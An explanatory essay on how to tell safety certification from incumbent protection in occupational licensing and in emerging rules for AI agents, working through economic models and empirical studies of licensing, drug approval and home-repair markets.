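# How to tell safety certification from incumbent protection in rules for software and AI agents

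## What is a safety certification, and how can it shield those already in the market?

A safety certification is a rule or scheme under which somebody checks a person, product or service against a standard of safety or competence. Examples include the state's check on a surgeon's training and the laboratory test behind a toaster's safety mark. Governments and private bodies both run such schemes. The consequences of going without certification vary. An accountant can keep a shop's books without taking the certified public accountant exam, but a surgeon who operates without a licence commits a crime.

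The surgeon's case is an example of licensing, a legal ban on doing a kind of work without official permission. Many American states licensed doctors and lawyers in the early years of the republic, loosened the requirements after about 1820, and by mid-century let almost anyone practise, according to Rottenberg's *The Economics of Occupational Licensing* (1962). The present system developed from the last quarter of the nineteenth century. In the 1950s, about 5% of American workers needed a state licence. By 2015 the figure was over 25%, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?* (2015), and one state licensed florists.

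Every safety check takes money or effort to pass, and that burden falls on whoever has not passed it yet. Economists call those already in a market incumbents and those trying to get in entrants. A burden or ban that falls only, or much more heavily, on entrants is an entry barrier. Almost any safety check is an entry barrier to some degree, which is why safety checks and entry barriers are easy to confuse.

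### From a label to a ban

The schemes run roughly from light to heavy.

| Scheme | Everyday example | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The ingredient list on packaged food | Selling the packet without the list |
| Registration | The number on show in a taxi | Driving a taxi without joining the register |
| Voluntary certification | The title "certified public accountant" | Using the title without passing the exam |
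| Pre-market approval | A new prescription drug | Selling the drug before a regulator has checked it |
| Licensing | A dentist | Doing the work at all without a licence |

Registration involves no test of skill. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) gives the example of numbered taxis, where a passenger robbed at night need only remember the number. Pre-market approval and licensing are hard to rank against each other, since one keeps a product off the market and the other keeps a person from working in an occupation. Type approval is a cheaper form of pre-market approval in which the regulator examines a design once and the maker may then sell every unit built to it.

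A scheme's name is a poor guide to how restrictive it is. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the "certified nurse aide". The title sounds like a voluntary credential, but nobody may do the job in a federally regulated nursing home without it, so in that setting the certificate is a licence. A scheme can also become more restrictive without any change to its name or legal status. States sometimes let only certified practitioners bill Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Uncertified practitioners there may still work, but they can't collect payment for treating poorer patients, which for some practices must come close to a ban.

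### Why check anyone at all?

Buyers often cannot tell good products from bad until they have paid, and sometimes not even then. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show how much damage this can do. In a dollar version of his example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between nothing and $20,000. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, but only the owner knows its value.

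Suppose a buyer offers $10,000 for a car. Owners who value their cars at more than that keep them, so the cars on offer are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to the buyer, who would be overpaying. If the buyer lowers the offer to $7,500, owners who value their cars at more than that drop out too. The average falls to $3,750, which the buyer values at $5,625, so the offer has to drop again. At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and ¾*p* to the buyer, both less than the price. Nobody trades, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

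Whether the market collapses completely depends on the numbers. If buyers valued each car at more than twice its worth to the owner, trade would survive. But in general, bad sellers lower the price that good sellers can get, which tends to drive the good ones out.

Akerlof listed institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, among them guarantees, brand names, chain restaurants and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. But in making this classic economic argument for certification, he also warned that private institutions that arise to vouch for quality concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

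Buyers are hurt when they can't judge quality, but bad work can also harm people who bought nothing. Friedman's example is an incompetent physician who mistreats one patient and sets off an epidemic. He thought this was the only argument for licensing that should carry much weight with a liberal like him, yet he still opposed licences, even for doctors. He reasoned that if the problem is ignorance, certification solves it by publishing who passed the test and letting people choose, while a licence adds only a ban on choosing someone who failed.

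That seems right for barbers and much less right for anaesthetists, because a certificate helps only buyers who have the time and ability to read it, and an unconscious patient can't. Nebraska's code, which the National Governors Association quotes, tries to separate the two kinds of work by setting conditions for a licence. The work must be able to do enough harm to justify restricting entry, and the practitioners must be highly independent and hard to supervise. Other criteria are whether the state can define the job clearly enough to distinguish it from similar jobs, and whether the general public ordinarily does the tasks for itself.

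### Why suspect the people asking for the check?

Customers hardly ever ask for licences, though one might expect them to if licences existed mainly to protect them. Friedman wrote that the pressure on legislatures "invariably comes from members of the occupation itself". Rottenberg found the same, and added that even the complaints about licensing come from rival trades. Beauticians objected to the barbers' laws, for example, and drain layers to the plumbers'. Friedman partly concedes an innocent explanation, which is that plumbers know better than anyone else what bad plumbing looks like.

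The less innocent explanation is that a restrictive rule can cost each customer little while benefiting producers a lot. Such a rule might add a dollar to the price of a haircut. No customer will give up a day to testify against that, but the barber's livelihood is at stake. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) builds a general account on this imbalance. Voters decide rarely, and on everything at once, so they have little reason to study any one rule. A politician who turns down ten large industries faces ten well-funded efforts to replace him, while the voters he protected barely notice. Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

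He also explained why an industry would prefer a rule to money. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, while control over entry keeps the gain among existing firms. By his estimate, the import quotas that protected American oil refiners cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash if there had been a way to keep new refiners from sharing it.

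Stigler's best illustration concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and weight limits are a sensible way to protect roads. But Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't change how much a given load wears the road, but a truck running between two stations competes with the railway.

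Stigler's statistics are weaker than his examples. He tested whether states where an occupation was larger and more urban licensed it earlier. All nine statistically significant results were in the direction he predicted, but more than half of his estimates were not significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". A critic writing in ProMarket calls his empirical work crude and points out that historians and political scientists had described the same behaviour years before. The mechanism he described has lasted, and it is a good reason to be suspicious of a rule, but it is not much evidence about any particular one.

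### How the shield works

Rottenberg examined whether a licence makes anyone richer. Suppose a state starts to require a year of barber school. Fewer people train, so haircuts become more expensive, and the higher price draws people in until it just repays the year of school. New barbers end up no better off than people in an unlicensed trade, but those who were cutting hair before the law passed collect the higher price without having paid for the school.

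So the gain depends on exempting those already in the market from the new requirement, and incumbents ask for this. Lawyers call it grandfathering. Rottenberg observed that without it, incumbents would have to pay the entry cost themselves and the profit would vanish. His argument also implies that requirements will keep getting stricter, because each generation of entrants, once in the market, gains by making entry harder for the next.

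Illinois's rules for barbers fit the prediction well. A 1909 law required anyone not already in the trade to serve an apprenticeship or attend barber school, and to pass an examination. In 1927 the state began requiring eight grades of schooling before an apprenticeship, and in 1929 it required both barber school and an apprenticeship. It added age standards in 1937, lengthened the school course from six months to nine in 1947, and from 1951 required student barbers to have ten years of general schooling. Some of these rules may have made barbering more hygienic, but that is harder to say of the 1939 amendment, which closed the trade to foreigners unless they had declared that they meant to become citizens.

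Licensing can also protect one profession from competition by another. Each licence has a scope of practice, the list of tasks its holder may perform, and a task on one profession's list may be off limits to a related profession. Written evidence to the Senate Judiciary Committee cites dental hygienists, who cannot perform certain tasks or open their own offices because the law reserves both for dentists.

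### Bootleggers and Baptists

A safety rule can protect incumbents even if the safety argument for it is true. The economist Bruce Yandle began working on federal regulation in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, companies were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. His 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, welcomed them because they removed lawful competition on Sundays. Regulators were content too, since a flat ban is easy to administer.

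The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, while the bootleggers have money at stake. Yandle later called his own idea a "crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It is crude partly because finding a bootlegger in the coalition does not show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. Sunday closing may or may not have cut drunkenness, and we can't tell which from the list of supporters.

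Most rules are backed both by people who want safety and by people who want protection from competition. Jason Furman, then chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Senate that carefully designed licensing can protect health and safety, but that licensing also sometimes works as an unfair barrier to competition (Furman, 2016).

The usual term for the bad outcome is regulatory capture. Stigler's article is the standard reference for it, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. People apply the term to almost any rule they dislike, so it needs a definition. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider regulation captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to suit the industry it governs, and when that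 industry intended this and worked to bring it about. The bias may lie in the wording of a law or in the way officials apply it. A rule that happens to suit an industry does not meet this test if the industry did not push for it.

They also grade capture by how much damage it does. Under weak capture, the industry's influence has made the rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the state scrapped the rule or replaced it entirely. Suppose a licence prevents injuries worth $100 million a year, but the trade has successfully lobbied for extra training hours that make nobody safer. If those hours cost the public $40 million a year, the capture is weak and the remedy is to remove them. If they cost $140 million and the trade can block every attempt to remove them, the capture is strong and the public would be better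 off without the licence.

Carpenter and Moss note that, under this definition, regulation can be only weakly captured even if its makers cared only for the industry, because the degree of capture depends on what the rule does for the public, not on anyone's motives. A rule written to help the industry may still keep out dangerous products, and one written to protect the public may do nothing except raise prices. Motives are mostly useful as a hint about where to look, but a legislature deciding whether to keep, amend or repeal a rule needs to know its effects.

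### Why AI agents make the question pressing

For most of the history of licensing, the new competitor was another person, such as a foreign barber or an ambitious hygienist. Now it may be an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction and can do parts of licensed work. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) describes developers building agents to order medical tests and change prescriptions. Lawyers and therapists also face competition from AI agents.

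Seven US states ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, instead wants states to license AI companies as health care providers. The American Medical Association, the main body of American doctors, has taken its own position on what such a licence should mean, according to *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). California's legislature has passed bills that affect attorneys as well as health care providers, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI bills have come before federal and state legislatures in recent years, and warns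 that badly designed rules can entrench incumbents.

The incumbents are harder to identify than they were with the barbers. They may be the doctors, therapists and lawyers whose work the agents can do, or they may equally be the first few AI companies to pass whatever test the legislatures settle on.

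## Why is it not enough to ask who gains from the rule?

Stigler thought people could infer a rule's purpose from its results. Announced goals can mislead, he wrote, so "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this reasoning, if a barbering law makes barbers richer, enriching them was probably its purpose.

A genuine safety rule and a disguised entry barrier have many of the same results. Svorny (1997) explains in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, a survey of the research, that both leave fewer sellers and higher prices. Those already in the trade will like the rule whether or not it makes anyone safer.

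Cotton dust damages textile workers' lungs, and American rules limit it. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to these limits once they had complied, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) quotes this remark as typical of how scholars infer a rule's motives from who gains by it. But even if the limits protect the large firms' profits, they may also give workers cleaner air.

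### When a minimum standard helps buyers

In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), Leland worked out when a minimum standard improves a market in which buyers can't judge quality (the blog Healthcare Economist goes through the algebra). Sellers differ in quality, and the better ones could earn more elsewhere. Because all sellers get the same price, the best stay away, as in Akerlof's used-car market. One more good seller would raise the average quality and so benefit every buyer, but she wouldn't be paid for that benefit, so the market supplies too little quality.

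A minimum standard removes the worst sellers. Average quality rises, buyers offer more, and some better sellers come in. But society loses whatever the excluded sellers would have done, so the net effect can go either way.

In Akerlof's used-car example, owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $20,000, each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, and nobody trades without a standard. Suppose the state bans the sale of any car worth less than $5,000 to its owner. At a price of $15,000, the cars on offer are worth between $5,000 and $15,000 to their owners, or $10,000 on average. They are therefore worth $15,000 on average to buyers, so buyers will pay that price and half of all cars sell. With a threshold of about $6,700, the price reaches $20,000 and two-thirds of the cars sell.

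Raising the threshold further does harm. If the state sets it at $10,000, only half of the cars sell, and buyers bid the price up to $22,500. The owner of a $20,000 car gained nothing by selling under the lower threshold but now gains $2,500. If owners like him wrote the standard, they would set it too high. Leland reached the same conclusion about professions that write their own standards.

According to Healthcare Economist, Leland found that standards do most good where buyers care a lot about quality, where they buy nearly as much when the price rises, and where better quality costs little to provide. In the blog's assessment, medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third. Metzger, who reworked the analysis for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that bad sellers generally drag down such markets (the "lemons" problem) and that a minimum standard may or may not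 help. He concluded that the problem can't justify a licence by itself.

Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, found a different benefit of licensing. Even a competent professional may be tempted to skimp when the client can't see the work. In Shapiro's model, training reduces this problem, so a licence that requires training can improve what clients get. It may raise total welfare if clients can't observe how much training a professional has. If they can, the licence leaves some people worse off and nobody better off, since clients who want a highly trained professional could have found one anyway. Certification also has a drawback, because professionals may over-train just to impress.

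Other economists doubt that standards help buyers even when some sellers are charlatans. Jonathan Berk, a finance professor at Stanford, argues that prices already fall to reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan. "But imposing standards to force them out reduces competition and raises prices," he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018). The disagreement is about how large the gain in quality is compared with the loss of competition, and knowing who gains from a rule doesn't settle that.

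### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may want a standard for reasons unrelated to keeping out charlatans. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a dominant firm can harm smaller ones. It can sell below cost until they give up, losing money now in the hope of higher prices later. Or it can raise their costs, so that they cut output and the price rises immediately. The dominant firm then profits even if no rival leaves. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

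The tactic pays if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. With that firm's output held constant, their condition implies a price rise of

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)ε<sub>s</sub>))

Here ΔMC is what the standard adds to the rivals' cost of making one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by ε percent and rivals expand their output by ε<sub>s</sub> percent. If the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and ε<sub>s</sub> is 2, the price rises by half of ΔMC. A standard that adds $10 to the cost of each rival unit then raises the price by $5, and the dominant firm gains if its own compliance costs less than $5 a unit.

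Incumbents can profit from a rule even when they have to pay for it too, so pointing to their own costs, as they often do, is a weaker defence than it sounds. Salop and Scheffman show that where entry is already difficult, a measure that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the industry's profits if buyers have few alternatives and the cost of an extra unit rises by more than the average cost.

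But the formula gives the same result whether or not the standard is worth having. A rule against kettles that catch fire may also cost a careful manufacturer $1 a unit and its careless rivals $10.

### A neutral regulator can favour familiar firms

Incumbents can gain from how officials apply a rule as well as from its content, and suspicion of capture is strongest when the gain comes from how it is applied. Earlier studies found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before sale in the United States, approved them faster for larger and more experienced firms. To find out whether this could happen without capture, Carpenter imagined firms with identical political influence and quality, and a regulator that cares only about its reputation for keeping the public safe.

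The regulator doesn't know how dangerous a new drug is. It starts from a guess based on drugs in general and revises it as trial results come in. The results are noisy, so each month of data reduces the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. Delay frustrates patients who want the drug. But if an approved drug turns out to be harmful, a recall can't restore the agency's reputation, so Carpenter treats approval as irreversible.

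In Carpenter's model, a regulator with perfect knowledge would approve any drug whose danger was below a limit set by how badly patients want it. A regulator that is unsure of the danger waits until its estimate is some way below that limit, because waiting might reveal that the drug is worse than it looks. The more uncertain it is, the more it can learn by waiting and the larger the margin it requires. It is slow only because it can't take an approval back, not because it dislikes risk as such.

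He then supposes that some firms make consistently safer drugs than others, and that the regulator learns which from their past applications. The regulator therefore starts out less certain about the safety of a start-up's drug than about one from a firm with twenty past applications, so it needs longer to review the start-up's drug.

Suppose that drugs vary in danger with a variance of 1, that differences between firms add another 1, and that a year of trials gives an estimate with a variance of 1. The regulator starts with a variance of 1 for a drug from a firm it knows thoroughly and 2 for a drug from a firm it doesn't know. Reducing the variance to 0.5 takes one year of trials for the familiar firm and a year and a half for the unfamiliar one.

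Carpenter proves that a familiar firm with a worse than average safety record can still get faster approval than an unknown firm whose drug produced identical trial data. This holds as long as the record isn't too bad and the review is fairly short, since a long review gives the unknown firm's data time to make up for its lack of a record. Delay also hurts small firms more, because a start-up may run out of money during a wait that barely affects a large company.

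Firms in Carpenter's model don't choose what to submit, which is an obvious weakness. *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004) lets a firm with private knowledge of its product decide whether to run more trials, apply or give up. Even without regulatory capture, large and experienced firms still generally did better, although small firms had the higher acceptance rate after long development.

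Incumbents can also gain because the regulator has no better source of advice. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) note that an entrant earns nothing while a new technology is banned, so it will recommend approval whether or not the technology is good for society. Its advice therefore carries little information. The incumbent has an existing business to lose, so its support is more informative. But it gives that support only if it expects to win the new market itself, which becomes less likely as more firms compete.

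Callander and Li use the example of FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, the leading American radio company, told the Federal Communications Commission that FM would interfere with AM stations and with television. The commission restricted FM, and listeners went without the better technology for well over a decade. Callander and Li explain this without corruption or capture. But RCA intended the result and worked for it, which comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Callander and Li's model covers only innovations that regulators can't test on a small scale, so it doesn't fit ordinary drug trials.

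The right remedy depends on why an agency favours large firms. Insulating the agency from politics should help if it favours them because they lobby it, but will do nothing if it favours them because it knows them. In that case, a start-up still needs an easier way to become known to the agency. Both causes may be present at once, and in Carpenter's model they reinforce each other.

### Early entrants in drug review

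In Carpenter's model, being first is also an advantage. He assumes that patients who have no treatment lobby hard for one and mostly stop once they have something that works. AIDS activists crowded the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing the drug ddI. To protest the price of AZT, an earlier AIDS drug, they instead chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and AZT's maker cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

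Suppose that 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60% of them. The regulator has a strong reason to review it quickly because it can cure 60,000 people. An identical second drug can cure 60% of the remaining 40,000, which is 24,000 people. Even a perfect second drug could cure only 40,000, so it would get a slower review than the first drug despite working better. The first drug loses this advantage if it is poor enough. If it cures 10% of patients and the second cures 90%, the regulator gains more by reviewing the second quickly.

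*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and co-authors, 2010) tested the prediction on 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006. It compared each drug's approval time with its order of entry for its disease, measured on a logarithmic scale so that a move from first to second counts as much as a move from fifth to tenth. Later entrants waited longer. A rise of one standard deviation in entry order was associated with 3.6 more months of expected review, and the pattern held throughout the period and in many subsets.

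The paper weighs two explanations for the penalty for arriving late. One is capture, in which the first firms into a market use their influence to slow down those behind them. The other is what it calls consumer co-optation, in which the first drug satisfies the patients who were pressing for approval, leaving the regulator less reason to rush. Under capture, the penalty should depend mainly on characteristics of the firms. But it depended heavily on characteristics of the disease, and firm-level effects seemed to matter little, so the paper favours co-optation.

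That is good evidence against the simplest capture story, though it has limits. All 1,080 drugs eventually won approval, so the study can't show whether late entrants were also more likely to fail. Drug companies fund some patient groups, which makes pressure from patients harder to separate from pressure from firms, although Carpenter thought the great majority of patient groups had no industry connection. The pattern also doesn't hold for every product, since the first firms into a category of medical device face delays of their own.

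Co-optation isn't harmless either. A better drug may wait longer because patients have stopped complaining, and its maker loses those months whatever the cause.

### Watching what buyers do

Incumbents can gain from both good and bad rules, so it makes more sense to look at how a rule affects buyers. Salop and Scheffman point out that a measure that raises costs and prices without raising demand surely lowers welfare. If demand rises as well, the gain may outweigh the cost. A useful certificate should therefore make people want the product more, while a rule that only keeps out competitors should just raise its price.

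Suppose buyers demand Q = 100 + s − P units at price P, where s is the extra value they place on a certified product. Sellers compete until price equals cost. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they do pay, added up over all units, which is Q²/2 for this demand curve. Before any rule, s is zero and each unit costs sellers 40. Certification adds 10 to that cost.

| | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus |
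|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Useful certificate (s = 15) | 50 | 65 | 2,112.5 |
| Bare barrier (s = 2) | 50 | 52 | 1,352 |

Under both rules the price is 50, and a seller whom the state exempts from certification but who still gets the full price earns an extra 10 a unit. The rules can be told apart only by the quantity sold, which rises if buyers value the certificate at more than it costs and falls if they value it at less. For the average American licence, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate that buyers' greater willingness to pay offsets only 80% of the price increase, which would make s equal to 8 here.

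A rule can pass the demand test without making the product much safer. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a regulator that sets a higher standard than the firm would choose. The firm runs more trials as a result, and doctors and patients see the results. People buy more because they are less uncertain, even if the average quality of products on sale hardly changes.

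Sales also depend on things like incomes and fashion, so anyone using the test has to isolate the rule's effect, usually by comparing places that adopted the rule with similar places that didn't.

### Where the demand test fails

The test counts only what buyers think a product is worth to them. Suppose the product is a gas boiler, and a bad one can blow up the house next door. Each boiler sold before the rule causes an expected 20 of harm to the neighbours, and each certified boiler causes 5. Buyers care little about harm to neighbours, so s is only 2 and sales fall from 60 to 52, as they did under the bare barrier.

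Without the rule, buyers gain 1,800 and neighbours lose 60 × 20 = 1,200, so total welfare is 600. With it, buyers gain 1,352 and neighbours lose 52 × 5 = 260, so total welfare is 1,092. The rule fails the demand test but nearly doubles total welfare. Most of the improvement comes from safer boilers, and a smaller part comes from having fewer of them.

Buyers can also misjudge the risk to themselves. Suppose a rule of little value comes with an impressive seal, which buyers value at 15 when it is worth 2. Sales rise to 65, but buyers' true surplus falls from 1,800 to 1,267.5 because they are paying 10 for something worth 2. If instead the seal is worth 15 and buyers value it at 2, sales fall to 52 while true surplus rises from 1,800 to 2,028. This is a problem for the test because the usual reason for a safety rule is that buyers can't judge quality, and sales are least reliable as evidence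 about the rule where that reason is strongest.

Finally, total sales can rise even when the rule prices some people out. If half the buyers in the example value certification at 30 and the other half don't value it at all, total sales still rise from 60 to 65, as they did with the useful certificate. But the first group now buys 40 units instead of 30, while the second buys 25 instead of 30 and its surplus drops from 900 to 625. Shapiro found that both licensing and certification tend to help people who value quality highly at the expense of those who don't. In an earlier paper, Shapiro showed that even the best possible minimum standard generally removes some products that people would like to buy.

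The surplus figures probably understate the harm to buyers who drop out. The five who now go without account for only 25 of the second group's loss of 275, because none of them would have paid more than 50 for a product that used to cost 40. But if the product is a dental filling, a patient may offer little only because they are poor. Svorny notes that some of these people will do the job themselves or hire someone illegally. If enough of them do, the average quality of the work people get can fall even though every licensed provider has improved.

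## Has occupational licensing made services better, or only dearer?

Prices and wages appear in ordinary statistics, so researchers can easily tell whether a service has become more expensive. Quality is mostly missing from those statistics, so they either infer it from what buyers will pay or measure it more directly, using evidence such as customer ratings, dental records and deaths. Most of this evidence suggests that licensing raises prices and does little for quality. The clearest exception is a set of early laws on midwives, which saved lives.

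### The average contested licence

Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that some American states license and others don't. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin doesn't, and Texas licenses opticians, who supply glasses prescribed by someone else, but Louisiana doesn't. Their data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households that began asking about licences in 2015, and covered 624,723 workers by the end of 2018.

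Kleiner and Soltas compared the same occupation across states, then subtracted the general differences between those states. Comparing licensed workers directly with unlicensed ones would mislead, because the two groups differ in age, education and nearly everything else the survey records. Suppose opticians are 30% scarcer in Texas than in Louisiana, and occupations that the two states license alike are 5% scarcer. The method would attribute only the remaining 25 percentage points to licensing.

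The method gives the wrong answer if something besides the licence makes opticians in particular scarce in Texas, and Kleiner and Soltas admit that they don't fully know why states' rules differ. But one plausible bias runs opposite to their result. Stigler argued that large occupations win licences sooner, which would make licensed occupations unusually large, and Kleiner and Soltas found that they were small.

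They estimate that licensing an entire occupation raises hourly wages by about 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment by a quarter or more. It also delays entry by about 1.1 years and reduces the number of workers aged 25 or under by 48%.

Kleiner and Soltas had no data on the quality of anyone's work, so they relied on people's choices of occupation. Getting a licence takes training time, which they valued at about 11% of lifetime income, and higher wages make up for some of that. If wages more than made up for it, licensing would attract people to the occupation. Employment fell instead, so the occupation must have become less rewarding overall. The size of that loss depends on how readily people change occupations. Kleiner and Soltas assumed, from earlier research, that a 1% fall in the net reward drives out about 3% of workers. Their welfare estimate implies a 24% fall in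 employment, so the net reward must have fallen by about 8%.

Buyers' spending can be interpreted in a similar way. Wages rose by 15% and hours by 3%, but employment fell by 24%, so buyers spent about 6% less on the occupation in total. They would have spent more if they had thought the improvement worth the higher price. Kleiner and Soltas assumed that spending falls by 2% when the price of a given quality rises by 1%, so services became about 3% more expensive for the same quality. Since wages rose by 15%, buyers' greater willingness to pay must have offset about 80% of the increase. In their model, buyers lose about 3.5% of occupational surplus, which is everything that workers and buyers gain from trading the occupation's services. Adding the workers' 8% gives a total loss of about 12%.

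The estimate for buyers is shaky. The 80% falls to 23% if demand responds much less to price than assumed, and rises to 92% if it responds much more. The estimated loss to buyers is also too small to distinguish from zero. The safest reading is that the average contested licence leaves buyers about as well off as before and makes the occupation a worse choice for people who have not yet entered it.

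The workers' part depends on the fall in employment, which is itself uncertain. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, the fall shrank from 29% to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the larger figure may come from differences between states in whole groups of occupations, such as health care jobs. They still found that workers lost out in every version of the analysis, but I would not rely heavily on the exact figure of 12%.

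Their method also assumes that buyers judge quality correctly and that bad work harms nobody else, because the demand test is reliable only under those conditions. They calculate that the result would reverse only if outsiders valued each year of required training about as much as buyers do. They think this is implausible for the occupations they studied, but concede that there is little evidence either way.

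Doctors and lawyers are not in the sample because every state licenses them, which leaves no unlicensed state for comparison. Among the occupations in the sample, a licence raises buyers' willingness to pay by more where licensing is more common. Extrapolating that trend gives an effect of about zero for occupations that no state licenses and about 50% for those that every state does, which is large enough for licensing to do good there. The extrapolation is uncertain because individual occupations vary widely around the trend. If it is roughly right, states have mostly licensed the occupations where a licence was worth having, and those still unlicensed are poor candidates.

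### What home-repair customers noticed

Customers' judgments of a service are more direct evidence than their spending. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large American website where people describe a job at home and tradespeople send quotes. Their data, detailed in the 2020 draft, cover more than a million requests.

Tradespeople could send the site proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge once it had checked the document, typically about six days later. The badge therefore changed what customers knew about a plumber, but not whether the plumber was licensed. It made no detectable difference to the plumber's chance of getting the job. A first review, which was usually five stars, raised that chance by 2.8 percentage points, on a site where only about 7% of quotes led to a recorded hire. Even on the most favourable estimate,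 the badge helped no more than an extra 0.06 of a star in the average rating would.

Farronato and colleagues also surveyed 5,219 people who had recently hired someone to work on their home. Fewer than 1% put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing that person. Of the 61% who knew their tradesperson had a licence, about half found out only when they signed the contract.

Licences may still be useful to customers who don't look for them. Those customers may trust the law to keep out bad electricians, just as airline passengers trust somebody else to have checked the pilot's licence. In the survey, 53% of people favoured licensing and 16% opposed it, although 37% didn't know whether the law required a licence for their own job.

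Farronato and colleagues also asked whether customers did better where the rules were stricter. They scored each state's rules for each trade on fees, exams, minimum age, schooling and experience, and compared 923,735 requests across 44 states and 18 occupations. One standard deviation on this scale is roughly the difference between Oregon's rules for pest controllers, who must be at least 18, pay $206 and pass two exams, and Rhode Island's rules for plumbers, who must be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years' experience.

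Tightening the rules by that much came with 2.2% fewer quotes per request and 3.2% higher prices. On jobs likely to cost over $1,000, it raised prices by more than a fifth. Customers under stricter rules gave no more five-star reviews and were no more likely to use the site again. They also did not post more requests, which they should have done if the stricter rules had made them more confident.

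Ratings capture only what a customer can see soon after the work, so they can miss problems such as Farronato and colleagues' example of a roofer who skips basic safety measures. The average recorded sale was about $240, so a 3.2% price rise costs the customer about $8. Suppose that stricter rules prevent an occasional house fire that would do $50,000 of damage. The rules would pay for themselves if they prevented one fire in every 6,250 jobs. The study had satisfaction data on 122,530 completed hires, which at that rate would mean about 20 fewer fires, far too few to show up in average ratings. Preventing such rare accidents might be the whole case for licensing electricians, though it hardly matters for painters.

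### Tightening a licence that already exists

Farronato and colleagues left out places where a trade had no state licence, so their study, like most research on quality, measured the effect of making a licence stricter rather than the effect of requiring one.

That research is mostly discouraging. Farronato and colleagues list studies of electricians, contractors, dentists, physicians and Uber drivers in which stricter rules had no effect on quality or made it worse. One of the earliest found that US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, though basic dental work cost more in those states.

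Accounting is a clean test because the states changed the same requirement at different times. The 150-hour rule raised the education needed to become a certified public accountant from 120 credit hours to 150, in effect adding a fifth year of university. Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, found that fewer people entered the profession and that the rule turned away strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under it left public accounting at about the same rate as other accountants, wrote about as well, and did not differ on other signs of quality in the job market.

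These measures are indirect, and none of them is a count of accounting errors. But if the extra year of study had made accountants much better, the improvement ought to have shown up somewhere in their careers. Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that the fall in entry was 13% greater among minority candidates than among others.

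School teachers are a partial exception. Bradley Larsen, one of Farronato's co-authors, found in 2015 that stricter licensing brought some gains in quality, mainly in high-income areas. This finding fits Shapiro's prediction that licensing helps people who can pay for quality more than those who can't. It also weakens states' usual defense of teacher licensing, that it protects every child.

### The midwives

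Unlike nearly all of this research, the work on midwives covers the introduction of licensing where there had been none. In 1900 most American mothers gave birth at home with a doctor or midwife, and only eight states licensed midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require a licence. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared the change in maternal deaths in places that introduced a licensing law with the change over the same years in places that didn't.

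Midwife licensing laws cut maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, or about 43 per 100,000 births, from an average of 648. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War, and the laws could help only the mothers who used one. If the laws didn't change that share, deaths among those mothers must have fallen by about 18%.

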